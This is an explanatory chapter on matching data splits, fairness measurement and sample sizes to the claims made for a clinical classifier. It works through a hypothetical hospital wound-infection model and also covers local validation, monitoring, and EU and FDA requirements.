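Kapoor and Narayanan traced some inflated scores to tests on the wrong population. A developer can avoid this mistake by writing down the claim the test should support before dividing the data. Baygin and colleagues recommend deciding what will be new when people use the classifier, such as a record, a person, a device or a hospital, and then holding out units of that kind. A single test set can be sound if it holds out the right unit, and rotating through several test sets does not correct a poor choice of unit.

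A hypothetical hospital group has records of operations at eight hospitals from 2019 to 2025. It wants a classifier that predicts at discharge whether a patient's surgical wound will become infected within 30 days. About 5% of patients get such an infection. Nurses will phone the patients the classifier flags.

### From the claim to the split

Each claim needs its own split and leaves something to assume. The results in the last column are invented.

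| What the claim covers | Split | Remaining assumption | What a report may then say |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases at the same hospitals | Random, if the cases are independent | Future cases come from the same distribution as past ones | The classifier found 82% of infections in a random sample of cases from the same hospitals and years. |
| New persons | Hold out whole patients, with all their records | New patients come from the same population | It found 81% of infections among people with no records in the training data. |
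| Later years | Train on earlier years, test on later ones | Coming years will differ from the training years no more than the test years did | Trained on operations up to 2023, it found 79% of infections in 2025. |
| New hospitals | Hold out each hospital in turn | The new hospital resembles those in the test | At hospitals absent from training, it found 78% of infections on average, and from 69% to 86% at individual hospitals. |
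| A different mix of groups | Any of these, with results for each group | Results within each group stay the same | It found 80% of infections in older patients and 74% in younger ones, so it would find 77% if each group had half of the infections. |

These sentences are in the past tense and state the conditions of the test. "The classifier finds 82% of infections" would be a claim about patients everywhere.

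Korkmaz notes that some tests need extra separation between the training and test periods, and a split by date needs such a gap when outcomes take time to appear. A patient who goes home on 31 December 2023 has no known outcome until the end of January, so a classifier trained on 1 January could not have learned from that case. To imitate use from 1 January, the hospital group would therefore need to leave December's patients out of training.

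It also helps to inspect a split before using it. *SplitLight* (Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for recommender systems, which suggest products or films. In one collection of film ratings, a test set containing the last tenth of the ratings covered nearly 76% of the period the data spans, because most ratings came early. A score from that test mixes predictions for the near and the distant future. In a set of shopping records, the share of test cases involving products absent from training rose from nearly 20% to 40% during the test period. The result of such a test depends on how long the developer plans to wait before retraining.

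### The target and the split for the hospital group

The group defines its target as patients who go home after abdominal surgery at a ninth hospital in 2027. It fixes one written definition of infection and allows only features already in the record when the patient leaves. The sepsis models showed how much the definition and the timing can change a score.

The target is new in both place and time, so the test holds out a hospital and a later year. The group trains a classifier on seven hospitals' operations up to 2023, uses their 2024 operations to choose settings, and tests it on the eighth hospital's operations in 2025. It repeats this, holding out each hospital in turn, and removes from the training data any patient who also appears in the test data.

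Structured splits can leave less data for training and give noisier, sometimes too pessimistic, estimates. Baygin and colleagues point out that a model trained on half of the data may do worse than the final model trained on all of it, which makes the estimate pessimistic. Rotating which hospital is held out reduces this problem because each model still learns from seven of the eight. Holding out hospitals would be too strict a test if the group planned to use the classifier only at the eight hospitals it already runs.

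The noise is harder to reduce, because it depends on the number of hospitals more than on the number of patients. If the TPR has a standard deviation of s between k hospitals, an approximate 95% margin for one new hospital is

t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the margin is 15 points for eight hospitals and 30 for three. Doubling the number of patients at each hospital would barely narrow it if the differences between hospitals are real.

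With very few hospitals, a random split can estimate the average TPR at new hospitals more accurately than holding out whole hospitals. The typical size of an estimate's error is √(bias² + standard error²). Suppose a random split is 3 points too optimistic and has a standard error of 1 point, which gives a typical error of 3.2 points. Holding out three hospitals has no bias in this example, but its standard error is 6/√3, or 3.5 points. With eight hospitals, the standard error falls to 2.1 points. But a developer cannot know whether the random split is 3 points too optimistic or 20 without trying a structured split, so it is best to publish both results, including the wide margin of error for new hospitals.

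### Choosing the fairness criterion

The developer should choose the fairness criterion according to the classifier's purpose. How far the developer can trust a result from another setting depends on the expected shift. An unnecessary phone call takes a few minutes of a patient's time, while a missed infection can be dangerous, so the hospital group chooses equal opportunity between older and younger patients.

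Its classifier uses age, diabetes and the length of the operation, all of which affect the risk of infection. The ninth hospital may treat more people with diabetes, each with the same risk as similar patients elsewhere. This would be a covariate shift, which can preserve calibration but change the TPR gap, so the group must measure the gap again there. If the classifier instead recognized infections from photographs of wounds, a change in infection rates alone would leave each patient group's TPR the same.

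The group also commits in advance to publishing the TPR, FPR and PPV for both age groups, because the gap between the groups can be small even when other measures have worsened. Yang and colleagues found that, among classifiers that recognize normal chest X-rays, the fairer ones had lower F1 scores.

### How many cases a fairness claim needs

A TPR gap is much harder to measure than accuracy, because only patients with infections count towards it and the sampling errors of both groups add to the uncertainty. If the groups have n₀ and n₁ infections in the test data, the approximate 95% margin for the gap is

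1.96 × √[TPR₀(1 − TPR₀)/n₀ + TPR₁(1 − TPR₁)/n₁]

With a TPR of about 80% in both groups, this gives the following margins.

| Infections per group | Margin for the TPR gap | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 points | 1,000 |
| 100 | 11 points | 2,000 |
| 400 | 5.5 points | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 20,000 |

A test on 2,000 patients from each group would measure an accuracy of 90% to within 1 point, but the TPR gap between the groups only to within 11 points. Adding patients from the larger group does not solve the problem, because the margin is still 11 points with 1,000 infections in one group and 50 in the other.

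A report of "no significant difference" between groups can therefore be weak evidence that the gap is small. If the true TPRs are 80% and 70%, a test with 100 infections per group will miss the gap about 60% of the time. Showing that a gap is small takes more data. If the true TPRs are equal, a developer needs about 1,100 infections per group, or 22,000 patients in each, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of more than 5 points.

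### Fixing the threshold and testing once

The nurses can phone 15% of patients, so the hospital group uses the 2024 operations to find the cutoff score that flags that share. At the ninth hospital, the group can keep either the cutoff or the share fixed. If patients there are sicker, the same cutoff might flag 22% of them, which is more than the nurses can phone. Keeping the share at 15% would keep the number of calls manageable but miss more infections. The group should test whichever rule it intends to use.

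Across the eight tests, the classifiers detect 768 of 960 infections (80%) among older patients and 474 of 640 (74%) among younger ones. The gap is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 4 points, which covers only sampling error at these eight hospitals. A single hospital with 120 infections in older patients and 80 in younger ones would have a margin of 12 points.

If the group dislikes the result and changes the classifier, the 2025 operations become development data, and the new version needs a fresh test, perhaps on operations from 2026. Even if the group is satisfied, the final classifier, trained on all eight hospitals, is a ninth model that the group has not tested. The earlier tests evaluated only the procedure used to train it. Retraining alone can change a fairness gap, so the group still has to check the final model.

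### Validating locally

The ninth hospital can first record the classifier's scores without showing them to staff. If 300 patients go home each month, about 15 will get an infection. After six months the hospital will have about 90 infections, enough to measure the overall TPR to within about 8 points. If the infections are evenly divided between the age groups, the margin of error for the TPR gap between them will be about 17 points. Collecting 100 infections in each group will take more than a year.

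Yang and colleagues found that a smaller gap at one hospital often failed to predict a smaller gap elsewhere, so the earlier tests are not a reliable substitute for the silent period. But during a longer silent period, more patients whom a nurse could have warned receive no call. A reasonable compromise is to decide before the silent period which TPR would be too low to begin calls, start them if the result is acceptable, and continue to collect evidence about the gap.

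Once the calls begin, they may prevent some infections and uncover others, but only among flagged patients. This is a form of the selective labels problem. Calling a random sample of unflagged patients would reveal missed infections, though at a TPR of 78% it would take about 77 calls to find one.

### What a hospital can monitor before outcomes arrive

Each case's outcome takes 30 days to appear, and it takes a year to collect enough outcomes to judge a fairness gap. Other signs are available sooner, but each can miss some changes.

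| What to monitor | Available | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values, units and codes | The same day | A shift among patients whose records are correct |
| Features within each group | Within weeks | A change in how often patients with the same features get infections |
| Share flagged in each group | Within weeks | Fewer severe and more mild cases, with the same total flagged |
| Antibiotic prescriptions after discharge | Within two weeks | Infections that nobody has treated yet |

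The first row matters because some sudden failures have simple causes, such as a laboratory starting to report blood sugar in different units. If only prevalence has changed within each group, the share flagged can also be used to estimate the new prevalence. None of the first three signs can detect a pure concept shift, such as when a new surgical thread causes more infections in patients with the same recorded features.

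Monitoring many signs produces false alarms. With 20 signs, monthly checks and a 5% chance of a false alarm per check, the hospital would investigate about 12 false alarms a year. Lowering the chance to 0.1% reduces this to about one every four years, but then only large changes trigger an alarm in a single month. With 300 patients a month, for example, the share flagged would have to rise from 15% to about 22%. Combining several months of data makes smaller changes detectable.

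An alarm is useful only if someone has to act on it, so the plan should name the person who can switch the classifier off and the result that would require doing so. When the cause of an alarm is unclear, the tests that Schrouff and colleagues used can help determine whether the patients, the outcomes or the features have changed.

### What laws and reporting standards require

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to consider the target population. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must take into account the setting where people will use the system, and developers must check them for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 15 requires developers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions and to design it to perform consistently throughout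 its life. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that may affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups.

These articles do not prescribe a kind of split, a sample size or a fairness criterion. Technical standards may eventually do so, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the only harmonised standard published by then concerned quality management.

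The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit the requirements because other product laws already give equal protection.

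The 2026 amendment also lets organizations that use high-risk systems, as well as those that develop them, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A hospital could use this provision to measure a gap between groups that it cannot detect from its ordinary records.

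If a system is already on the market when the requirements take effect, the law will generally cover it only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A change in the patient population does not count as a design change, so an old classifier can end up being used on patients unlike its original population without coming under the new rules. For systems that the rules do cover, the Commission can no longer impose a template for monitoring plans, but it must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

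The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices and explains its expectations in legally nonbinding guidance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final guidance, covers how a device maker can describe planned changes to a model and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorized such a plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, which suits models that need retraining as the patient population changes.

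The Federal Register's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* announced broader draft guidance in January 2025. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *AI as health care*, the draft encourages makers to validate performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor devices for drift. The FDA put the final version on the lower-priority list of its agenda for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

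Medical researchers also have a reporting standard, TRIPOD+AI, which replaced a 2015 version in 2024. Its 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models includes justifying the sample size, describing differences between the development and evaluation data, explaining any steps taken to address fairness, and giving results with confidence intervals for important subgroups. A study can follow the standard and still use a data split that doesn't match its claim, but readers can see the mismatch from what the study discloses.

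Such disclosure has to be specific. Baygin and colleagues consider "10-fold cross-validation was used" insufficient. They want authors to state which unit they kept together when splitting the data into folds, how they prepared the data and chose the model, how many cases each class had, how they treated missing values, and how they combined the results.
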